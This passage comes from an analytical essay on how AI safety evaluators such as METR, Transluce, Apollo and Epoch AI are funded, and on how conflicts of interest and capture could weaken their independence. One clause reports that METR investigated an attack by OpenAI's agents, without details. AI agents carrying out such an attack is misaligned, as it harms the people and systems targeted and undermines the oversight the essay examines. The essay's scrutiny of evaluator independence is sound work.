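In September 2026 Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Smith that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers all causes and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI will go public. Fore (2026), in *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*, puts total US giving in 2025 at $617.2 billion, so the increase would be about 6.5%. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated an increase of at least $37 billion a year. Both estimates depend on AI companies' valuations and would be too high if those valuations fell.

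Nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. The $40 million in Fore's title was for farmed animals, and other AI workers will prefer global health or their old universities. But even a small share would matter to a field this small. One per cent of $40 billion is $400 million, more than a fifth of what Manifund expects safety funders to give in 2026.

Half of Berger's condition has since been met. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, selling shares at $83 and raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The price reached $114.99 that day and closed just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The closing price valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan (2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). The Associated Press gives $1.5 trillion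 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), probably because it counts more shares. Both figures are below the $2 trillion that people had originally expected, according to Tangermann (2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

The value of such promises can change quickly. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but would have been worth about $155 billion at the day's highest price and about $131 billion at the close. The 5% for the Public Benefit Fund would be worth $65 billion to $75 billion at the two reported valuations, and $100 billion at the hoped-for $2 trillion.

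Little of this money can reach charities yet. Pollard reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI has not gone public. Some of the first gifts will also go elsewhere. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

### Why scrutiny may depend on share prices

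In a September article, Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The comparison exaggerates the present position, since most safety money still comes from Coefficient, whose founders' wealth originally came from Facebook. But Facebook's parent, Meta, also develops AI, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The comparison will become much more accurate if the expected gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff arrive.

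Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator raises $10 million a year, 38% of it from developers' staff. If the companies' shares lost 80% of their value and the staff cut their gifts in proportion, the evaluator would lose about $3 million, or 30% of its income.

The visible share of staff money may understate the risk. Suppose another 40% of the evaluator's income comes from a foundation that keeps half its wealth in the same shares. The foundation's wealth would fall by 40%, and if it cut its grants by the same proportion, the evaluator would lose a further 16% of its income. The total loss would be about 46%, even though the foundation might not look like an industry donor. The evaluator's own savings could fall at the same time. Epoch AI says it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio.

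Donors wouldn't necessarily behave so mechanically. An employee who has given shares to a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants later) can't take them back, and the fund can sell them before a crash. But a frightened donor might stop giving altogether.

Epoch AI argues that any gains from holding AI shares give it more money when its work matters most. If AI becomes very powerful very quickly, AI companies will probably be worth more, and the groups that study them will need bigger budgets. This is partly reasonable, but share prices don't track danger closely. Investors might sell a company's shares because it borrowed too much or a rival undercut its prices, even though its models were just as capable. A company short of money might also cut its own safety staff, and outside evaluators would then lose income just when they had more to check.

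Dependence on share prices could also affect an evaluator's judgement before any crash. A damning report that lowered a developer's share price would also reduce the value of the donations the evaluator later receives. A single report would rarely have a noticeable effect on a company worth over a trillion dollars, so the temptation to hold back seems weak for now. It would be stronger for campaigners who want to stop the companies from building their most valuable products.

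### When a donor failed

The field suddenly lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had backed the FTX Future Fund, a charitable programme that began that February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. AI safety was one of its main causes. By September, the fund had committed more than $160 million. When FTX collapsed, the fund's whole staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

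Groups that had already received money from FTX risked losing it, because the managers of the bankrupt exchange tried to recover its gifts to repay customers and creditors. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return a $1.25 million grant. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a rough tally of effective altruist grants, shows a steady decline after 2022.

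Open Philanthropy, which was funded by a separate fortune, limited the damage by inviting groups that had lost FTX money to apply for help. A fall in AI shares would be less sudden than FTX's collapse and would not normally force anyone to return past gifts. But it could reduce the wealth of Anthropic's founders, hundreds of staff donors, Tallinn and the OpenAI Foundation in the same month, and Coefficient might be poorer too. Fewer donors would then be able to replace the lost funding.

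### Remedies and their costs

The most popular remedy is to find more donors. Coefficient now describes itself as a multi-donor organisation, and Berger said at a public discussion in July that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in future. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. FAR.AI, a safety research group, is closer to that goal than Epoch AI. It raised over $30 million in commitments in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters, including the AI Safety Fund, which is managed by the developers' trade association.

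Having more donors protects a group if one of them commits fraud or loses interest. It gives much less protection against a fall in AI share prices if the new donors all work at Anthropic. Coordinating several donors also takes time and money. Lightcone Commons charges a standard 5% on top of grants to cover its platform and evaluators, which would be about $2.3 million on a first round of $45 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round with two funders involved confusion, delays and a backlash from some of its evaluators, as the head of the company that runs it admitted, though the second funder may not have been the cause.

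The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments, and it says no single donor dominates. This excludes the fastest-growing source of money in the field. Astralis seems able to manage without it so far, since it planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. The rule would protect its independence more fully if it also covered donors who own a lot of AI shares.

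By default, Coefficient and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, donate any stakes they acquire in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This lets Coefficient fund work on AI policy without gaining if the policy favours a company it has invested in. The drawback is that the profits buy mosquito nets instead of funding AI safety research, and Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Moskovitz and Tuna also moved their own Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether its grants to AI groups, if it makes any, will depend on Anthropic's share price.

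An endowment offers the most protection, as shown by the Future of Life Institute, which is free of its main donor, but it is expensive. To support an evaluator that spends $10 million a year, a fund that pays out 5% a year must hold $200 million. Endowing the whole safety field at its expected 2026 level would take about $37 billion, a third of the Anthropic founders' pledge at the offer price. Donors who think the most dangerous years of AI are close have good reason to spend the money now. An endowment paid in Anthropic shares would also give the recipient no protection until it sold them.

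A reserve is much cheaper. The evaluator in the illustration could replace two years of lost staff gifts with about $6.1 million in cash or government bonds, as long as its other donors kept giving. It could finish the work it had begun, but would then have to find new donors or shrink. Donors could pay for the reserve in 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell their shares, without waiting to see whether the $40 billion a year arrives.

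## What counts as industry money and as a conflict of interest

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit, which tests AI systems, received 38% of its 2025 income from people who worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and nothing from the companies themselves. "No money from developers" and "more than a third from the industry" are therefore both accurate descriptions of its funding, and the disclosure lets readers choose between them.

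A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to sway it. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, having a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing. Some conflicts must be eliminated, but the university can often manage the others and let the research continue. AI groups also have to decide whether to eliminate or manage any conflict created by each kind of support they receive.

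### Grants and fees from developers

A grant from an AI developer is the clearest case of industry money. Even a gift without conditions can influence the recipient if the company gives every year, because the staff know the company will decide again and can guess what would annoy it. The danger depends on how well the recipient could manage without the money. The Partnership on AI, which got 53% of its 2025 revenue from companies, is much more exposed than a group that gets 2% from them. The Future of Life Institute refuses grants from AI developers.

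A company that pays a fee gets a specific piece of work in return. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, thinks evaluators ought to charge, as their counterparts in older industries do. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients for a fair market price. It refuses any work where the payment depends on the result. It also refuses grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can't reward a favourable report with a donation.

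Apollo's rules protect each piece of work from bribery, but a developer can still reward an evaluator for favourable findings by hiring it again. An evaluator with hundreds of clients could easily withstand losing one. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an evaluator that depends on their fees can't risk offending many of them.

Transluce also allows paid evaluations, although it had done none by November 2026. If it does one, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same, even when the developer uses the results to satisfy a regulator. Without the requirement on developers, a company could quote a favourable result without saying it had paid for the test.

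### Free model use

METR takes neither grants nor fees from AI companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that an evaluator receiving these tokens isn't financially independent, because tokens are the main thing the companies sell. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling the tokens, but says they would fetch millions of dollars.

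The tokens for METR's August investigation at OpenAI cost roughly $22,000 per researcher per day. The work was unusually intensive, but few nonprofits could pay that much regularly.

How much this compromises METR depends on how it uses the tokens. When it uses a company's tokens to test that company's model, they cover a cost that exists only because of the test, so METR is no richer. But METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for itself. Those tokens are a subsidy and differ little in practice from a grant. METR doesn't state the value of the free tokens when it describes its funding. If it published a yearly figure at list prices, with evaluations separated from other uses, readers could judge Gyges's objection for themselves. Transluce's rule is to disclose free computing credits in each piece of research that used them. This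 identifies the research that benefited, but not necessarily the amount of credits.

### Gifts from staff, past and present

An employee's gift is harder to classify. Someone at Anthropic may donate to an evaluator because they want outsiders to watch the company more closely, and the company doesn't choose where the money goes. But employees often own shares that could lose value after a damaging report, and a few may help decide how much access the evaluator gets. Matched gifts are even harder to classify. If an Anthropic employee gives shares and the company matches the gift, part of the donation is company money, but the employee chose where it went.

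In 2025, 32% of Transluce's income came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. These figures don't show how many people gave. If one person gave the whole 32%, Transluce would have reason to worry about that person's opinion of each report. Fifty donors would be much less likely to all stop giving at once, unless Anthropic's share price collapsed.

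The five-to-one ratio between the companies means that when Transluce evaluates an OpenAI model, its larger financial tie is to the staff of OpenAI's competitor, so any bias might make the evaluation too harsh. To account for this, Transluce's policy requires it to disclose, alongside the results, any funding from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

METR also said, while raising money in 2025, that it would consider donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that the donors weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Transluce's 38% would have been within that limit. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

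The donation page gives neither a date nor a reason for the change, beyond a general statement that independent donors keep METR's evaluations trustworthy. METR probably made the change because its work had changed. By the summer of 2026 it was assessing whole companies and investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents, and people would have had reason to doubt an investigator that got 40% of its income from the company's staff. METR could also afford a strict policy, since in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

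Both groups' definitions depend on whether the donor works for a developer. Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. If an engineer donates a few days after leaving Anthropic, the published percentage excludes the gift, although the engineer may still own the same shares. METR's ban doesn't mention former employees either.

Donations from former employees of AI developers could arguably be left out of industry money, because these donors no longer take the company's instructions or control access to its models, and some may have left because they disagreed with it. But if the concern is that donors lose money when a report hurts the company, their shares matter more than their job. An organisation could ask donors to disclose any large holding in a developer, wherever they work. Some would refuse, and the organisation would have to decide whether to accept their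 money anyway.

### Foundations and board members with AI shares

Transluce's policy treats the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer because largely the same people govern the foundation and OpenAI, the company. By the same reasoning, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic will own outright, should count as one too.

Private investors are harder to classify. METR lists recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round. As worded, METR's published policy requires it to refuse $100 from a junior Anthropic engineer but allows it to accept a far larger sum that originates with one of the company's early investors. METR could defend the difference by arguing that an investor like Tallinn doesn't decide what METR's evaluators get to see. But if the rule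 is meant to protect against donors' financial interests, it excludes the donor with the smaller stake.

Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient's main funders had invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, an indirect donor has less influence over METR than a direct one, because it would need RAND's cooperation to apply pressure.

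If a grant counted as industry money whenever the donor had any wealth in AI companies, few groups would be free of it. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) by the summer of 2024. AI Now received $2 million from the MacArthur Foundation as part of the Humanity AI initiative, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding Round*. MacArthur's link to the industry is weaker because its fortune came from insurance, but almost any large foundation with money in index funds owns some AI shares. A workable definition therefore has to depend on how much of the donor's wealth is in AI companies, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

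Shares held by a board member raise a separate problem, because directors help set the budget and choose who runs the organisation. Tallinn's seat at the Future of Life Institute is one example. Transluce's policy requires directors as well as staff to report possible conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation. At a minimum, it bars anyone with a "significant financial interest" in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Directors seldom carry out evaluations themselves, so this automatic bar may never apply to them.

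The policy also doesn't define "significant", so Transluce has to decide how many Anthropic shares are too many. It defines "direct equity" as a holding tied to one company rather than spread across a diversified fund, but none of its rules use the term. Based on that definition, index funds probably don't count.

### Four groups' rules

| Group | Grants or fees from developers | Gifts from developers' employees | Free model use | Personal and other financial interests |
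|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses both | Refuses, including gifts made at an employee's direction | Accepts, for evaluations, research and engineering | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports |
| Transluce | May accept, with disclosure; received none in 2025 | Accepts, and publishes the share of income | May accept, and discloses it in the research | Owns no developer's shares; recuses staff with a significant interest |
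| Apollo Research | Charges for evaluations; refuses other grants and investments from those it evaluates | Not mentioned in its published norms | Not mentioned in its published norms | Recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation |
| Epoch AI | Accepts commissions; promises to disclose sponsors and their access to data | Not mentioned in its FrontierMath statement | Not mentioned in its FrontierMath statement | Invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares |

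METR is the strictest about cash, but not necessarily the most independent in every respect. Epoch AI measures trends mostly from outside the companies and can do much of its work without their permission. Apollo's clients pay openly for a service, whereas METR receives valuable tokens without an invoice. Anthropic's own test is that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR and Transluce would probably both pass a narrow reading of this test, but under a broad reading, Transluce's donors and METR's tokens would need some discussion.

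### Jobs, marriages and rivals

A policy that covers only donations will miss some of the strongest ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, for covering whether staff work for a developer now but not whether they recently did or hope to. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the form's question about simultaneous employment was correctly answered "no". METR had disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman links to those disclosures, but the form's question was too narrow to reveal them.

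Talks about a job at an AI developer may tempt a researcher more than most donations do, because a grant pays for the whole organisation, while a job can multiply the researcher's own salary and bring shares. Past jobs are harder to judge. Tom Cunningham, for example, left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Former employees know where to look, and a field this young can't easily do without them, but they may still have friends at the company or shares in it. The journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule in this field would let organisations use former employees' expertise while telling readers about the connection.

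Ties to competitors are another omission. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. An assessor whose shareholder competes with its client has a possible motive to be too severe, or might pass on what it learns. There is no evidence that Goodfire has done either, and Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic still holds the shares or has any control. When American cardiology associations write guidelines, they treat a tie to a competing manufacturer as relevant. A person with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

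The most personal case involves METR's investigation at OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board soon afterwards. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. This answers the charge that he was helping to govern OpenAI during the investigation, but it doesn't settle whether he was already discussing the board seat then. Curi doesn't say when those discussions began.

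METR also uses a general test, because no list of forbidden ties will cover everything. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the person who has it contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would trust the work materially less after reading this account. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test from METR's conflict policy.

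This is a good test because it covers marriages and job offers as well as shares. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would see things, and people in a small field get used to its connections. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Staff who work there every day may think a friendship with an Anthropic researcher is too ordinary to declare.

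Bak-Coleman thinks the evaluators would fail their own test if people looked at them afresh, and asks how the public would react to an environmental watchdog with the same ties to BP and Shell. The comparison is apt for appearances but less fair on substance, because METR refuses the companies' cash and has repeatedly published criticism of them, and because hardly anyone outside this circle yet knows how to do the work. But Bak-Coleman's point is about public trust, and the public won't trust evaluators because of good intentions it can't see. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. The firm would probably know little about AI, which is an advantage for this purpose.

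### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI models. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. The following month, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% on the problems against a previous best of 2.0%, and featured the result in its marketing, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding around the same time, but didn't explain what OpenAI had received in return.

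It did so after a LessWrong discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the questions and answers, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the questions.

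Epoch AI said it delayed because its contract required OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role publicly. It had asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, and it conceded that it should have done this more systematically. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and according to the LessWrong post, many of them had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

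The secrecy was worse than the funding. Epoch AI had approached several funders and needed a lot of money to build a test of this quality, so taking OpenAI's was defensible. But OpenAI had the test's problems and most of the solutions, which its competitors lacked, and readers of the o3 result in December had no way of knowing this. OpenAI had promised Epoch AI verbally that it wouldn't train its models on the problems. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a written promise would have been worth a little more, since breaking it would carry a greater legal risk. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could still have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this or trained on the problems, but the arrangement left outsiders unable to rule out either.

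Epoch AI then promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce sponsors publicly without being asked. It could use the 50 problems with secret answers to check whether OpenAI's models did suspiciously well on the rest. It also kept its right to test any company's models and publish the scores. OpenAI gave up less, since it still owned the problems and Epoch AI still needed its written permission to share them. OpenAI also commissioned a further set of harder problems.

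In a chart of FrontierMath scores from April 2026, Our World in Data (2026) still notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Only 12 problems are public, however, so most readers can't repeat the test even though they know about the conflict.

A rule about donations wouldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI was a customer. Epoch AI's mistake was to sign a contract that let OpenAI decide when the public could learn it was the sponsor. Epoch AI could have refused that clause or delayed the launch until OpenAI agreed to be named.

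### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored and helped draft SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. He also co-founded and partly owned Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Gray Swan launched publicly in mid-July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. On 19 July, Friedman reported in the online magazine Pirate Wires (2024) that the company seemed well placed to supply the audit data the bill would require, and called this a potentially significant conflict of interest.

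Within a week, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it had no position on the bill, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It added that Hendrycks would give up his whole stake to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and would stay on as an adviser without pay or shares. By one later account, he gave away about $20 million of AI company equity because of the criticism. The bill passed both houses (Fortune, 2024), but the governor vetoed it in September.

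The stake probably had little influence on the bill. The Center for AI Safety was set up to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI and would have wanted a law like this whether or not its director owned any shares. According to Friedman, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had also contacted the centre. But Gray Swan's answer about auditing was incomplete, and its promise about future products wasn't binding. A company that does no audits can still sell more safety products if a new law makes developers nervous about safety.

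Giving up the shares meant that Hendrycks could no longer gain from the bill's passage, but he had still owned them while his organisation was helping to write it. He seems to have been more careful with xAI, which he also advises. He told TIME that he holds no shares in it and takes a salary of $1 a year. If he had made a similar arrangement with Gray Swan before the lobbying began, his opponents would have had little to report.

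### What disclosure, recusal and divestment can cure

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy and the easiest to apply to small or unusual ties. It lets readers discount a finding, but they still won't know by how much. Someone who learns that Anthropic's employees supplied 32% of Transluce's income may ignore a sound report on Claude or still accept a biased one. Disclosure also has to come before people rely on the work. Epoch AI's full account was candid, but it appeared after OpenAI had received the publicity from o3's score.

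When only one person has a conflict of interest, recusal does more than disclosure because it keeps that person out of the affected work. At Open Philanthropy, a grant investigator with a conflict might have to tell the people approving the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw altogether. The requirement depended on the conflict and on other factors, including whether anyone else could reasonably do the review.

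AI safety organisations often can't exclude everyone who has a personal tie to the company under review. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges's account, and only some of them evaluate models. If everyone with a friend or former colleague at Anthropic stood aside, the assessment of Anthropic might not happen. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, had the same difficulty. Its draft policy, *Request for Feedback*, therefore required recusal in relatively few cases, such as a romantic relationship with an applicant that was current or had ended within the past year, and relied on being very open about the rest. This is reasonable for a small field, but it depends heavily on disclosures that outsiders can't check. Recusal is easier when someone is negotiating for a job with the company under review, because a team can usually spare one person. METR could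 have asked its team member in that position to choose between the assessment and the job talks.

Divestment removes the financial interest itself. It works best when a person can sell before the relevant work begins and has no other connection to the company. It can't remove a friendship, a reputation that depends on the company's success or the effect of decisions already made. People can similarly avoid conflicts that come from holding a position by not taking it. Coefficient Giving discourages its staff from joining the boards of groups it funds, since a director owes loyalty to the group, and suggests they attend as observers instead.

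None of this helps much when the whole organisation has the conflict. Transluce can recuse a researcher who owns Anthropic shares, but recusal can't address the fact that Anthropic's employees help to fund the salaries of all its staff. Transluce can publish the share of its income that comes from those employees, as it already does, set a ceiling on their gifts, as METR once did, or refuse them, as METR does now. If it had refused them in 2025, it would have had to replace 38% of its income that year. The gifts on offer may be much larger once Anthropic's staff are free to give away more of their shares in 2027.

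## Capture: whether money and closeness change what organisations say

Critics of the field fear capture, meaning that an organisation comes to serve the interests of those it is meant to question, whether or not anyone intends it. Transluce might publish the same reports if it refused gifts from Anthropic's staff, but critics doubt that money makes so little difference. Studies of other industries give good reason to take this fear seriously. The direct evidence on AI nonprofits is thin, and most of it fits more than one explanation.

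### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows.

1. An organisation needs something that AI developers or their shareholders can withhold, such as money, access to models or future jobs.
2. Its staff can foresee which topics, findings or phrases would put that at risk.
3. They give this some weight when they choose questions, hire colleagues and edit drafts.

The organisation therefore ends up easier on developers than it would otherwise have been, even if no developer ever asks for anything.

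Dependence on companies is easy to show, since METR needs access from them and the Partnership on AI gets about half its revenue from them. It is also usually safe to assume that staff can predict what would displease a funder, though a donor at Anthropic who wants closer scrutiny of the company may be happiest with a harsh report. People disagree mostly about how much weight staff give to displeasing funders, and whether any opposing pressure is as strong. One such pressure is the need to be trusted, because an evaluator that nobody trusts is of little use to regulators, journalists, or even a developer that wants a credible endorsement.

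Critics use the word "capture" for at least four different things.

| Mechanism | What happens | Does anyone change what they say? |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A donor pays for a statement or for silence | Yes, knowingly |
| Self-censorship | Staff drop a question or soften a sentence to avoid trouble that nobody has threatened | Yes, sometimes without noticing |
| Selection | Donors fund groups that already agree with them, and those groups grow | No |
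| Shared outlook | Funders, evaluators and developers' staff learned to think about AI in the same places | Not at the time, though the ties may have shaped their views earlier |

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), a study of corporate giving in the United States, describes cases from other industries that come close to the first three. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from an electricity company and sent the state regulator comments copied from the company's lobbying material. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the company. In St Louis, a coal company stopped funding the local NAACP branch after it criticised coal. Other branches that heard about this could infer that criticising a donor might lose them funding, even if no donor told them so. In 1994 the oil company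 Mobil's foundation budgeted $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda, noting that a scientist's findings there were already "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities".

Supporting a funder sometimes does damage an organisation's reputation. The gay and lesbian rights group GLAAD endorsed a merger between the telephone companies AT&T and T-Mobile without disclosing that it had received money from AT&T. When the press reported the endorsement and the funding, GLAAD's president and six of its directors resigned.

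People who work in digital rights describe milder pressures. OpenGlobalRights' *Unpacking funder influence over digital rights nonprofits* reports on a workshop in June 2023 with 30 people from nonprofits, funders and universities. Participants were asked to rate how freely nonprofits could act without worrying about a funder's reaction, and most placed themselves near the middle of the scale. Some had written reports with complete freedom, while others had to recast projects in corporate language. They also said that when a large donor changes its priorities, groups that rely on it feel they have to follow, though the donor may not intend this. These are the participants' own impressions, and people don't always notice when they censor themselves.

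### Ties between technology companies and their critics

Much of the research on technology companies counts financial ties without establishing what effect they have. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared the companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, using mainly the professors' own websites and CVs. Of these, 49 had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020, and 33 of those gave enough information about their funding.

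Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point in their careers. When Abdalla and Abdalla added past jobs, internships and support during graduate study, the total rose to 32 (97%).

Because 97% of the professors had ties, only one is left to compare with the others, which makes the effect of the ties harder to study. The 58% who were funded can be compared with the rest, but Abdalla and Abdalla didn't check whether these 19 professors wrote more gently about the companies than the other 14. Among all AI professors with known funding, 58% (48 of 83) had also received company money, which suggests that the companies were funding AI research in general rather than seeking out ethicists.

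Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money distorts research whatever the donor intends, because academics who need grants will adapt their questions to the people who award them. They point out that Google itself has used this argument, when it questioned a watchdog's reports on Google because the watchdog had received money from Oracle, a rival. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that technology companies meant to influence anyone. Lawsuits revealed the tobacco industry's intentions by forcing it to release internal documents, but no comparable collection exists for technology companies.

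AI nonprofits are more vulnerable to losing a company grant than the academics in this study, because a small nonprofit may have to lay people off while a tenured professor still has a salary. But many AI nonprofits refuse grants from developers, so neither percentage is a good guide to how common such ties are among them.

Goldenfein and Mann, a legal scholar and a criminologist at Australian universities, traced technology companies' money to digital rights groups, including both direct gifts and money from class action settlements. When a company settles a claim by millions of users, each user's share would often be tiny, so courts can approve a settlement that pays charities instead. One foundation, set up with money from a Facebook privacy settlement, paid $100,000 each to the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and $200,000 to the Center for Democracy and Technology.

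Goldenfein and Mann conclude that some of these groups have long-term financial relationships with the companies, which makes it harder to tell whose interests they share. The warning is fair, but settlement money differs from ordinary patronage because the company pays it as a result of users suing, and a nonprofit might even gain from more lawsuits. The worry is stronger where the company can negotiate over which charities benefit. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation both went on to lead or support campaigns against facial recognition, so the money didn't soften their positions on that subject, though it may have on others.

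### What nonprofits told regulators after a gift

*Hall of Mirrors* goes further by comparing what nonprofits did before and after a company gave them money. When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must consider them. Bertrand and colleagues gathered comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with the tax records of foundations linked to large American companies. Their sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received a corporate grant and commented on a rule.

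They first tested whether a company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule soon after the company gave the nonprofit money. Some pairs, such as a health charity and a drug company, might often do so anyway, so the researchers compared each pair with its own usual behaviour. In a typical year, a given pair had a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. That chance was 76% higher if the company had donated in the same year or the year before, or 46% higher under the strictest statistical controls. Under those controls, donations made the year after a comment showed no such link, which is evidence against the idea that companies were rewarding nonprofits for commenting.

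Next they used software to measure how similar the wording of the two sets of comments was. After a recent gift, a nonprofit's comments were closer to the company's by 4.7% of a standard deviation. When the researchers compared each pair only with itself, the figure was 6.1%, but with much more uncertainty. Both shifts are small. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the 6.1% shift would move an average pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

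Similar words don't always mean similar opinions, so Bertrand and colleagues also scored how negative each comment was. They found no link between gifts and matching tone, which they take as evidence that the nonprofits weren't using the company's vocabulary to argue against it. But this result also means the study has no direct evidence that nonprofits changed their positions.

The agencies seem to have paid more attention to companies whose recent grantees had also commented. The agencies' published explanations of the final rules were about 16% of a standard deviation closer to those companies' comments. Other private contact between a company and the agency could explain this, but the result held when the researchers controlled for the company's lobbying spending.

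Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may adjust their comments in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a relevant rule comes up. The timing fits the first explanation better, because a company's and a nonprofit's comments were more similar than usual right after the company gave to the nonprofit. But a company with good lobbyists could produce the same pattern by timing its gifts to upcoming rules. The second explanation is less damning of the nonprofits but not much better for the public, because an official who doesn't know about the gift will mistake a company's ally for an independent voice.

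Not all corporate giving works this way. An earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of US corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

The effect could be larger or smaller in AI. The link between gifts and shared commenting was stronger in industries dominated by a few companies, and only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But research and policy groups, which most resemble AI evaluators, seemed less responsive to gifts than other nonprofits, although this difference was barely detectable. The study also left out gifts made directly by companies or by their executives, because they couldn't be traced. In AI, personal gifts from founders, investors and staff matter more than gifts from corporate foundations, so repeating the study on AI developers would miss most of the money.

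### Evidence from drug studies

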